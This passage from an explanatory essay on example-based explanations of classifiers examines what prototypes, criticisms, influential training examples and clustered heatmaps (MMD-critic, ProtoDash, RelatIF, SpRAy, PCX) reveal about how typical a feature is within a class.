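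Prototypes can therefore put a tighter limit on a minority type's share than random images can, but they miss small types that random images sometimes include. If ten random images all have a property, they support the claim that more than about 74 per cent of the class has it. If ten MMD prototypes are all of type A, and the types are as separate as in the example, B can make up at most 5 per cent. Ten prototypes would never include a member of a 4 per cent type, whereas ten random images would include at least one about a third of the time. In the robin class with 900 perched birds, ten prototypes would be nine perched birds and one in flight, if the similarity is again either 1 or 0.

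An individual prototype is harder to interpret than the set. The first is the member with the highest average similarity to the class, so it is typical in the sense of being central. The program chooses each later prototype to make the set match the class better, which may mean adding a rare member. Mann's view that prototypes stand for typical members therefore fits the first picture shown better than the third.

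### What a criticism stands for

For members that the prototypes represent badly, Kim and colleagues add criticisms. The program finds them with the witness function, which compares an image's average similarity to the class with its average similarity to the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

When the only prototype is an A image, a B image has a value of 0.2 − 0, or +0.2, which means that B is under-represented. An A image has a value of 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, because A makes up 80 per cent of the class but all of the prototypes.

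In a talk on the method, Kim and colleagues present prototypes as the majority and criticisms as the minority. The selection rule doesn't guarantee this. The program selects images where f is far from zero, whether positive or negative, so A and B tie in the example. It also adds a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another, which rules out two identical images. A user who asks for two criticisms will therefore get one B and one A, and the A is an ordinary member of the class. Printing the sign of f beside each criticism would let the user tell them apart.

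The rule also does not favour the smallest minority. If a class has 80 images of type A, 15 of type B and 5 of type C, and the only prototype is an A, the witness values are −0.2, +0.15 and +0.05. B therefore ranks above C because it is the larger of the two groups without a prototype. An image that resembles nothing else in a class of 1,000 has a value of only 0.001.

Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms chosen from a set of handwritten digits "clearly capture outliers". The program's bonus for diversity may explain this, since an outlier differs from every other criticism. Jitkrittum asks what the program would select without the bonus. For photographs of dogs, the criticisms included dogs in costumes, which Kim and colleagues describe as unusual but potentially frequent. A criticism shows that the prototypes misrepresent part of the class, but finding the size of that part requires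 counting its members.

### Four participants and six groups of animals

The evidence that criticisms help people comes from a pilot study with four men, although the researchers' slides list three participants. Each question showed six groups of closely related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and one randomly chosen photograph. The participant had to say which group the photograph belonged to, so guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. Every participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice.

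The groups appeared in one of four forms. One form showed 100 images per species. The other three had the same number of images as each other and showed either prototypes, a mixture of prototypes and criticisms, or a random sample.

| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random sample | 55% | 1.31 |
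| 100 per species | 56% | 1.86 |

These apparently large differences come from a study with only 72 scored answers. If each form had an equal number, the gap between the first two rows is about two answers. Jitkrittum also points to the tiny number of participants. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, objected that people might have done as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another wanted a comparison with existing methods for finding outliers, but the paper did not include one.

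One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find a group's defining features in the prototypes. This is plausible, because a contrast can show which property matters, but nobody asked the participants how common any property was.

### Weights as estimates of a share

MMD-critic counts each prototype equally, so it needs five prototypes to represent a class that is four-fifths A. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) instead gives each prototype its own weight. Its formula is the same except that a non-negative weight wⱼ replaces 1/m for each prototype.

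*An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) explains that the program works in rounds. In each round, it picks the image whose average similarity to the class most exceeds what the current weighted prototypes account for, then recalculates all the weights to minimise the discrepancy. To summarise a dataset with several classes, a researcher runs the program on each class separately, so the weights can be used to compare parts of one class but not the sizes of different classes.

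In the ten-image class, the first prototype is an A with a weight of 0.8. Adding the second, a B with a weight of 0.2, reduces the discrepancy to zero. These weights equal each type's share of the class. The table shows how the three methods would present this class to a user who asks for two prototypes, assuming that each of the covering method's balls contains only one type.

| Method | Prototypes | Number attached to each |
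|---|---|---|
| Covering | A, B | 8 and 2 images |
| MMD-critic | A, A | None |
| ProtoDash | A, B | 0.8 and 0.2 |

The weights need not add up to 1. After the first round the total is 0.8, so the user can see that a fifth of the class still has no representative. Gurumoorthy and colleagues suggest that a later version could make the weights add up to 1. A single A prototype would then have a weight of 1, and the user would lose this warning.

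Real similarities are usually partial, and a prototype's weight then no longer equals the share of the class it represents. Suppose that different images of the same type have a similarity of 0.5 and each image has a similarity of 1 to itself. With one prototype of each type, the weights become 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B, a ratio of three to one instead of four to one. If the program adds a second A prototype, the two A prototypes get 0.3 each. A low weight can thus mean either that an image represents few members or that another prototype already represents the same ones. This complicates a suggestion by Gurumoorthy and colleagues that the examples with the least weight can serve as criticisms.

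Experiments by Gurumoorthy and colleagues show that ProtoDash's selection responds to the mix of examples in a dataset. ProtoDash chose 200 prototypes from a pool of 1,500 handwritten digits to represent other sets of 5,420 digits. In some of these sets all ten digits were equally common, and in others one digit made up 30 to 100 per cent. When a set contained only one digit, ProtoDash picked almost nothing else from the pool and put all the weight on that digit. MMD-critic and k-medoids, which divides the data into clusters and picks the most central member of each, each chose the same prototypes whatever the set contained. Gurumoorthy and colleagues give a detailed count only for the sets with one digit, so it's unclear how closely the weights would follow a share of, say, 70 per cent.

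Prototypes can also mislead readers when they are chosen from one group to represent another. Using data from a large retailer, the researchers looked for regular customers who best represented the members of a loyalty scheme. The chosen customers' weighted average number of visits was in the top 1 per cent for regular customers, and their spending was in the top 2 per cent. Of the 100 with the largest weights, 83 joined the scheme the following year. The chosen customers represented loyalty members well but were very unusual among regular customers, so a caption that named only the group they came from would give readers the wrong reference class.

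### What counts as similar

All three methods depend on a measure of similarity, and different measures can produce different prototypes from the same images. Suppose a class contains ten robin images. Eight show reddish birds, four on branches and four on lawns, and two show pale birds, one on a branch and one on a lawn. If the measure compares only the birds' breasts, MMD-critic's first two prototypes will both be reddish. If it compares only the backgrounds, MMD-critic will choose one bird on a branch and one on a lawn, regardless of colour. Both prototypes could then be pale, although only a fifth of the class is, and still match the class perfectly by that measure.

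Bien and Tibshirani chose to compare digits with a distance that ignores the thickness and slant of the strokes. This suits a program that reads postal codes, but the resulting prototypes don't show how many people write with thick strokes. The prototypes also depend on the radius of the balls. At the smallest radius they tried, every image became its own prototype, while with larger balls a single prototype represented a wider variety of images.

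The measure also determines whether the examples depend on the classifier. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) observe in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that use real examples, that researchers usually select prototypes without relying on the model. If someone chooses prototypes from photographs of actual robins by comparing pixels, the explanation will be the same for a classifier that relies on the bird's breast and one that relies on a watermark. Choosing from the images that the classifier labels "robin" involves the classifier only in deciding which images belong to the class.

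A researcher can make the selection depend more on the model by comparing its internal responses to two images, for example in its last hidden layer. Kim and colleagues did something similar for their animal photographs, using 2,048 numbers that an image network computed for each picture, so the prototypes summarised the photographs as that network represented them. They left similarity measures designed for evaluating a model to future work. Poché and colleagues doubt that such measures reliably reflect a model's inner workings, and they found no agreement on which is best. They also warn that people may not see why two examples count as similar. If both objects are red and round, a viewer may attribute the similarity to colour when the model responded to shape.

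### Examples judged by their predictions

Some researchers define a typical example by the classifier's output and ignore its similarity to other members. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, define it as the instance that maximises the predicted probability of a class. Their illustration is a patient with high blood sugar and other characteristic signs of diabetes. In symbols, the typical example for a prediction t is

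arg max p(f(x) = t)

where f is the classifier and x ranges over the training data or all possible inputs.

Suppose the classifier gives each A image in the ten-image class a probability of 0.90 and each B image 0.99. By this definition, the typical example is a B. MMD-critic would choose an A, even if the two probabilities were swapped. The definition picks the highest score, so it has the limits already described for top activations. Yet Jin and colleagues list k-medoids and MMD-critic among the algorithms that produce typical examples, and neither maximises this probability. A designer who follows the framework could therefore present either the most confident case or the most central one as typical. Jin and colleagues also tell designers that they may show variations within the class or edge cases, which would at least warn users that one example doesn't represent the whole class.

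Predictions can also serve as a test of examples that another method has chosen. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose a "non-representativeness" score, which is the average loss between the prediction to explain, y*, and the model's predictions for the N examples:

(1/N) Σ l(y*, f(xᵢ))

The loss l is low when the model gives an example the intended label. A second score measures how far apart the examples are. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez calculated both for six prototypes per class, using a classifier that labelled 92 per cent of rotated handwritten digits correctly.

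| Method | Non-representativeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | 0.04 | 8.81 |
| MMD-critic | 0.30 | 9.59 |
| ProtoDash | 0.70 | 11.01 |

The score does not measure how many members of a class resemble an example, so it cannot show that k-medoids best represents the classes. In the ten-image class, the two B images would get a perfect score of 0 if the classifier labelled them correctly with complete confidence, although they leave out 80 per cent of the class. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez treat the score mainly as a measure of faithfulness to the model, and they point out a drawback of the low diversity of k-medoids. Its examples of the digit 4 suggest that a 4 has a thin stroke and an open top, while the other methods also found thick strokes and a closed top.

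A score of 0 may be a bad sign if the reference class is all real fours. A classifier with 92 per cent accuracy gets some of them wrong, so a faithful sample should include a few of its errors. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, a random sample of the test digits would score about 0.08 on average. The ProtoDash examples are useful because they suggest that the classifier may mistake a 7 for a 2 and a 4 for a 5, but their high score alone doesn't show whether they include too many mistakes to represent the whole class.

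### Prototypes ranked by activation

More recent systems use "prototype" in yet another sense. *XSPLAIN* (Galus, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for three-dimensional objects stored as clouds of small, soft-edged blobs. When it labels an object, the system highlights the regions that most influenced the label and shows training objects that produce a similar response in one of its channels. Galus and colleagues call these training objects representative. For each channel, the system takes the highest activation anywhere in each training object and keeps the few objects with the highest values.

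Lists of top inputs use this selection rule. The program does not compare objects with the rest of their class or try to match proportions, so the few objects it shows are compatible with almost any share, as the 20 recipes were earlier. The reference class also changes, because the objects illustrate what activates a channel rather than what the members of a labelled class are like.

A second stage of training makes the top examples clearer. The program recombines the channels so that each one dominates the response at the place where it is most active, then adjusts the final layer so that every prediction stays the same. But it measures this dominance, or purity, only on the current prototypes, so a channel could become very pure on its strongest examples and still respond moderately to unrelated shapes. In a study, 51 participants chose XSPLAIN's explanations as the best 48.4 per cent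 of the time, significantly more often than those of competing methods. The participants judged which explanation they preferred, so the result does not show whether the prototypes represent the rest of what activates a channel.

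## Training examples with the largest influence

A prototype can summarise a class well without having noticeably affected the classifier. Researchers who study influence look for the training examples that did affect it, by asking how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data. They could remove the example, retrain the model and compare predictions, but doing this for each of 50,000 training images would require 50,000 further rounds of training. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) popularised a method from 1970s statistics that estimates the change without retraining.

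### What the formula estimates

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its average loss over n training examples as small as possible. The loss L is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Koh and Liang give one training example z slightly more weight in this average and calculate how fast the loss on a test example z_test changes:

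I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training example's loss, a list showing how strongly each parameter affects it. Extra weight on z pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers this loss, hence the minus sign.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table that describes the curvature of the average loss. Where the curvature is high, moving the parameters quickly raises the loss on other training examples. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of those examples, and it limits how far z can move the parameters.
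- ∇L(z_test) converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the test example.

If I is negative, giving z more weight lowers the test loss, so z is helpful. Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, which should change the test loss by about −I/n. Some later work reverses the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

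Koh and Liang compared these estimates with actual retraining. The two matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits and had a correlation of 0.86 for a neural network with only 2,616 parameters. Researchers dispute whether the estimates work for larger networks. Poché and colleagues report that Basu and colleagues found them fragile, because the derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point that training has reached. Bae and colleagues replied that the formula approximates something other than the effect of retraining, which is still useful for explanation.

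### Why unusual examples rank highly

Logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted properties of the input and converts the total into a probability, shows most clearly which examples the formula favours. If the classifier gives the correct label of an input x a probability of p, the gradient has length

(1 − p) × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the size of the input. For inputs of equal size, an image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.2 has a gradient of 0.8, and one whose label gets 0.99 has a gradient of 0.01. The first gradient is 80 times as large. A robin photograph with a probability of 0.2 may well show a pale or half-hidden bird, or a flycatcher that somebody labelled "robin" by mistake. Koh and Liang conclude that outliers can dominate a model's parameters.

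The comparison leaves out the curvature and the match with the test image, and either can change the ranking. Suppose the image with a probability of 0.2 shows only a reddish breast, the image with 0.99 shows only a metal ring on a bird's leg, and a new photograph shows both equally. Few training images show a ring, so the curvature is 0.001 for the ring and 0.1 for the breast. Dividing each gradient by its curvature gives influences proportional to 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the breast and 0.01/0.001 = 10 for the ring, so the ring image ranks first despite its far smaller gradient. If the new photograph shows no ring, the ring image has no influence on it. In this example, the low curvature also raises the rank of an unusual image, but that image is unusual because it has a rare property, not because its error is large.

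An image that strongly influences a prediction may not belong to the predicted class. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish, using the internal responses of an existing image network. Some of the most helpful training images for recognising one fish were dogs. In the digit classifier, some training images of sevens made the model less likely to recognise another seven. Users therefore cannot assume that the most influential images for a "fish" prediction show typical fish.

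### Limiting an example's overall effect

Because an outlier moves the parameters a long way, it can affect many unrelated predictions. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, correct for this by dividing an example's influence on a prediction by its effect on the whole model. One version of their score is

|I(z, z_test)| / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z)‖

where the denominator measures how far the parameters move. Suppose that an outlier changes the test loss by 2 and moves the parameters by 10, while an image resembling the test image changes the loss by 1 and moves the parameters by 1. Plain influence ranks the outlier first, by 2 to 1. RelatIF ranks the similar image first, by 1 to 0.2.

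Barshan and colleagues retrieved the most helpful training images for 10,000 test images. They counted the different training images retrieved and averaged the probabilities the model gave to those images' labels.

| Images retrieved | Different images, influence | Different images, RelatIF | Average probability, influence | Average probability, RelatIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top image, handwritten digits | 2,704 | 8,582 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
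| Top five, photographs of objects | 4,869 | 26,381 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

With plain influence, each top-ranked training digit was the explanation for almost four predictions on average, and most of these digits were difficult for the model. The digits ranked first by the correction, RelatIF, had nearly as much influence. For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training image and retrained the model. The test loss rose by an average of 0.0106 with plain influence and 0.0084 with RelatIF, a difference that could be due to chance. The parameters moved about a tenth as far with RelatIF.

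Plain influence and RelatIF returned different kinds of examples for a model that classifies surnames by language. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", plain influence returned Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese, such as "Bakai" and "Jugai". RelatIF returned "Gasyukov", "Tsarakov" and other Russian names ending in "kov".

Barshan and colleagues describe the RelatIF examples as more typical, and they are certainly less odd. But the rule selects examples that are similar to the test case, and these may not be typical of the class. Most Russian names in the data could end in "kov", or only one in twenty. A high probability does not show that an example is typical either, since a classifier can be confident about a rare kind of image. The network that classified photographs of objects was right on only 73 per cent of its test images, so images with an average probability of 0.91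 may be easier to classify than the ordinary members of their classes.

Outliers can also be the right explanation when the input is odd in a similar way, as Nematov (2024) points out in *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability*. Nematov's method, AIDE, discards influential examples that are too different from the input. It groups the rest by whether they helped or harmed the prediction and whether they have the same label as the input, so it would list a dog that helped with a fish separately from other fish that helped.

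### Rare examples that a network memorises

Influence favours rare examples partly because of large errors and low curvature, and partly because rare examples are hard to replace. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 robin photographs show perched birds and one shows a bird in flight. If someone removes a photograph of a perched bird, the network can learn the same thing from the other 998, but no other photograph can replace the one of the bird in flight. Leaving out one example at a time therefore measures how hard each one is to replace, and typical members of a large class are easy to replace.

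Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this without Koh and Liang's formula. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each network a random 70 per cent of the training images. Each image was thus part of the training data for about 1,400 networks and missing for about 600. Its influence on a test image is the difference between the two groups:

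P(test image correct | training image included) − P(test image correct | training image left out)

An image's memorisation score is its influence on itself. A score near 1 means that networks get the image's label right only if they were trained on it. Images with scores near 0 were clearly typical, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them all reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore included many useful examples as well as mistakes.

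Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class in which the training image raised the chance of a correct label for the test image by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images (2.9 per cent of the test set). For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had such an effect. The two images looked alike in most pairs, and where the effect was above 40 points, they were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

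An experiment with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, showed that these effects are narrow. When the researchers removed all the training images in such pairs, accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent. These images made up less than a tenth of the test set but accounted for almost the whole loss. This suggests that a training image in such a pair stands for a small minority of its class.

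The search considered only training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, so it can't show how often a highly influential image is typical. It found no highly influential image for about 97 per cent of the ImageNet test images. Most predictions presumably depend on many images that each contribute a little, so the top-ranked image for such a prediction may have little effect.

### Sentences that shape a language model

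Language models learn from too much text for anyone to remove each piece in turn, so researchers approximate the formula. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) credits Grosse and colleagues with first using influence functions on large language models, in 2023. It reports that Grosse's team found the scores reflected surface features of the text more than its meaning, although higher-ranked passages became more abstract in larger models. It also cites a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

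Such results are hard to judge if nobody knows which texts taught the model the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this by training small GPT-2-type models twice, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported a particular fact. They kept the test cases that only the model trained on the full collection got right, and checked whether the removed sentences ranked highly for influence on those cases. They ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself".

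When the target construction was "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars", it appeared in up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences for the largest model. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was only 30 per cent, although an ordinary keyword search found them perfectly. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

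The results for facts were weaker. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both things that a fact connects, such as Paris and France, and 66 per cent mentioned only one. The ranking may still be right. The removed text also included many sentences that mentioned only one of the two, so some of these may have helped to teach the fact.

About 22 per cent of the top sentences had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name great weight in a very short sentence. Like RelatIF, this step is meant to stop examples with large gradients from dominating, but here it favoured another unusual kind of example.

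As with the 20 recipes earlier, even a perfect score on this test would not show that the top ten sentences are typical of those that contain the construction. The rankings may also be unstable, because the researchers trained each model from only one random starting point, and they note that influence estimates are sensitive to this.

### One prediction or the whole model

Mann thinks influential images stand for typical members, but doesn't distinguish between an impact on the model's parameters and an impact on its predictions. RelatIF divides an example's influence by its impact on the parameters, because favoring examples with a large impact on the parameters brings up outliers.

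Koh and Liang used an example's influence on its own loss, or self-influence, to find wrong labels. They switched the labels of a random 10 per cent of 4,147 training emails between "spam" and "not spam", then simulated a person checking the emails with the most self-influence first. This found the switched labels sooner than checking emails at random or in order of loss. High self-influence is evidence that an example represents only a minority of its class, and often that it is mislabelled and should not represent the class at all.

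What an influential example stands for depends on the prediction being explained. In the experiment with dogs and fish, the two most helpful training images for one test photograph showed the distinctive characteristics of clownfish. Even if they are typical clownfish, that does not make them typical of the 900 fish. If the test image is itself typical and RelatIF finds training images that resemble it, those images will probably be typical too, but the evidence for this comes from how someone chose the test image. A researcher could draw 100 test images at random from the "robin" class, retrieve the top training image for each and count how many show a reddish breast. A count of 80 would support a claim about what usually influences "robin" predictions, but not about the share of robin training images that show a reddish breast.

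A hospital example gives the clearest support for the minority reading. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They first removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, leaving three who returned and one who did not, and the model made many errors on other children. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Because the researchers knew the data, they could tell that these four were all the children in the training set and about 0.02 per cent of its patients.

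The total influence of a group is a better guide to what is typical than the influence of single examples. Suppose 700 photographs of robins with reddish breasts each have an influence of 0.001 on a prediction, while five odd photographs each have an influence of 0.02. The odd photographs fill the top five places, but their total influence is 0.1, compared with 0.7 for the 700. Poché and colleagues cite later work by Koh's group that found such sums rank groups reasonably well. Each of the 700 has little influence partly because the other 699 can replace it, so the sum may still understate the influence of the property they share. Retraining the model without any of the 700 would measure their joint effect directly.

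## Heatmaps grouped across a whole class

A heatmap is a local explanation, one that accounts for a single prediction. Mann objected that viewers often can't tell which other images it applies to. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by computing a heatmap for every image in a class and sorting the heatmaps into groups.

### A tag in the corner

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years as a benchmark. One classifier was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises small patches of an image statistically and adds up weighted evidence. They did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and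 80.5 per cent for the older program. (Average precision is high when the images that a classifier ranks as most likely to show a horse really do.)

The researchers made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It starts from the score for "horse" and divides it among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

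Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here R is the relevance of a unit and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, those units get relevances of 4 and 2. The relevance of all the pixels therefore adds up to the original score.

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. For one photograph, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap instead highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the photograph's source. When the researchers edited out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's score hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse". Researchers call a right answer given for an irrelevant reason a Clever Hans error, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was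 watching his trainer's reactions.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag like this. The heatmap can't show how the classifier recognised the other four-fifths, and a program that found only tagged horses would have had much lower average precision than the classifier did. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, where the classifier often responded to the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier relied mainly on the tag, which seems right for the tagged photographs but too strong for the whole class.

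The same classifier recognised boats by the water below them in almost all the boat photographs. A single heatmap of a boat on water would look like no better evidence of a flaw in the classifier than a single heatmap of a tagged horse, although the horse heatmap represents only about a fifth of its class.

Averaging the heatmaps also doesn't show whether a feature is relevant across the whole class or only in a minority of its images. Lapuschkin and colleagues point to the highlighted corner in the average horse heatmap as a sign that the problem affects the whole class. But a corner with a relevance of 10 in 200 photographs and 0 in the other 800 has an average relevance of 2, the same as a corner with a relevance of 2 in all 1,000.

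A reader who looks at only a few heatmaps can miss a rare strategy, just as one who looks at a few random images can miss a small subgroup. If a classifier uses the tag for one image in a hundred, about 90 per cent of random samples of ten heatmaps will contain no example of it.

### From single heatmaps to groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which has four main steps:

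1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph in the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell, so that photographs of different shapes become comparable.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and look for groups with few links between them.
4. Inspect the photographs and heatmaps in each group to work out what the classifier responded to.

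The third step uses spectral clustering. The program makes a table W with a 1 wherever either of two heatmaps is among the k most similar to the other, and a 0 everywhere else. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 7 for a class of 1,000. A second table, D, lists how many links each heatmap has. The program then calculates the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

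which are numbers that summarise how the links are arranged. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Four heatmaps that form two separate pairs, for example, have eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Groups of real heatmaps usually have some links between them, so researchers look for a few values close to zero followed by a clear jump. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

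The analysis showed that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies to recognise horses. It responded to a horse and rider, to hurdles and other features of riding competitions, to a tag in an upright photograph, or to a tag in a wide one. The network's heatmaps formed a single connected group, and so did the photographs when the researchers clustered them without heatmaps. The four groups therefore reflect how one classifier treated the photographs as well as how the photographs looked. The data prototypes described earlier can miss this distinction, because researchers often choose them without using the classifier.

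SpRAy also exposed a fault that the researchers had overlooked when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the extra space by copying pixels from the edges. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced a strip of blue sky, and the network had learned to treat the strip as evidence of an aeroplane. Replacing the strip with random noise lowered the average "aeroplane" score more than any other change they tried, while replacing it with sky blue lowered the score much less. These averages confirm that the strip matters, but they don't show whether it has a small effect on every aeroplane image or a large effect on a few.

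### The size of a group

Once every heatmap belongs to a group, we can estimate how common a group's strategy is by dividing the size of the group by the size of the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe their groups mainly by content, so the following numbers are invented, except that the tags add up to a fifth of the class.

| What the heatmaps highlight | Photographs | Share of the class |
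|---|---|---|
| Horse and rider | 450 | 45% |
| Hurdles and surroundings | 350 | 35% |
| Tag in an upright photograph | 120 | 12% |
| Tag in a wide photograph | 80 | 8% |

The tag accounts for 20 per cent of the class but is split across two groups, so a viewer who read each row as a separate strategy would underestimate its share. The program probably separated the groups because fitting upright and wide photographs into the same square grid changes the tag's shape. Somebody has to recognise that both groups show the same property before adding their shares.

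If the 1,000 photographs are a random sample from a larger collection, the 20 per cent figure is also subject to chance. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, assuming the program sorted every heatmap correctly.

Counting the photographs with a tag doesn't show how often a classifier relies on the tagged property, because a classifier can ignore a property that is there. Both of Lapuschkin's classifiers found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles. The heatmaps showed that the Fisher vector classifier responded to the hurdles, while the network responded to the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. The same photographs would therefore count towards a "hurdle" strategy for the Fisher vector classifier but not for the network.

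A highlighted tag also does not prove that the label depends on it, because the classifier might have recognised some tagged horses without the tag. A researcher could remove the tag from all 200 tagged photographs and count how many lose the label "horse". If 150 do, the label depends on the tag in 15 per cent of the class.

These shares describe the real class (photographs that show horses), not the predicted class (photographs the classifier labels "horse"). To find out how many of the "horse" labels are due to tags, someone would have to run the same analysis on the whole predicted class, including the mistakes.

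Artificial data let researchers check the method against a known answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a test on handwritten digits where half of the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. SpRAy separated the heatmaps for the zeros into two distinct groups, one for colour and one for shape. This is encouraging, but a shortcut that covers half a class and changes the colour of the whole digit is much easier to find than a small mark on a few photographs. According to the study, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering over other ways of grouping heatmaps.

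### Where a classifier looks and what it responds to

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it groups them by position. Suppose a classifier relies on reddish breasts, and the breast is on the left in one robin photograph and on the right in another. If each heatmap has a relevance of 1 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere, the distance between them is √2, the largest possible for two such heatmaps. A third heatmap that highlights a branch in the same cell as the first robin's breast would be at a distance of 0 from the first heatmap. SpRAy would therefore group the first robin's heatmap with the branch heatmap rather than with the second robin's.

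The faults that Lapuschkin and colleagues found all had a fairly fixed position, which suits SpRAy well. The tag was at the bottom of the photograph, the water was below the boats, and the artificial strips were at the edges. The network's horse heatmaps may have formed a single group partly because horses appear in different places and poses. Finding no separate groups is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has only one strategy.

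A heatmap also doesn't show which property of the highlighted region the classifier responded to. If a robin's breast is highlighted, the property could be its redness, its outline or the texture of the feathers. The viewer has to infer which, whereas rules that state how many cases they cover also state their conditions in words. Editing the image can help. Lapuschkin and colleagues added the tag to a car and the label changed, so they could be confident that the tag mattered and not just the grass near it.

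### Ordinary and unusual predictions

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, avoid grouping by position. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), treats each unit in a layer of the network as a detector of some concept. It adds up each unit's relevance to a prediction over the whole image, giving a list of numbers, ν, with one entry per unit. A reddish breast on the left and one on the right should therefore produce similar lists.

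The program fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists from all the training images in a class. This describes them as several clouds of points, each densest at its centre:

p(ν) = Σ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

In the formula, μᵢ is the centre of cloud i, Σᵢ describes its shape and spread, and N is the bell-shaped density around the centre. The weight λᵢ is the estimated share of the class that belongs to cloud i, and the weights add up to 1. Each centre is a prototype, which here means a typical way of reaching a prediction rather than a typical image. The program still illustrates each prototype with the nearest training image.

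Dreyer and colleagues label many of their prototypes with the number of training images closest to each, so a viewer can work out what share of the class each prototype represents. This number can differ from the mixture weight λᵢ because an image between two clouds counts toward only one prototype but contributes to both weights.

The prototypes often correspond to recognisable kinds of image. For "hen", they separated brown, white and black birds, and for "ice bear", they separated bears on ice from bears in water. Others exposed problems in the data. The class "tiger cat" included tigers, and one prototype for "pickelhaube", a spiked military helmet, showed men in uniform with their heads out of frame. Cropping during training had removed the helmets, and the network had learned to recognise the uniforms.

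The program judges whether a new prediction is ordinary by calculating log p(ν), which is low when the network used an unusual combination of concepts. It then subtracts the nearest prototype from ν to show which concepts the network used more or less than expected. One flamingo photograph was slightly less ordinary than most because the network relied unusually heavily on water and less than usual on the colour red.

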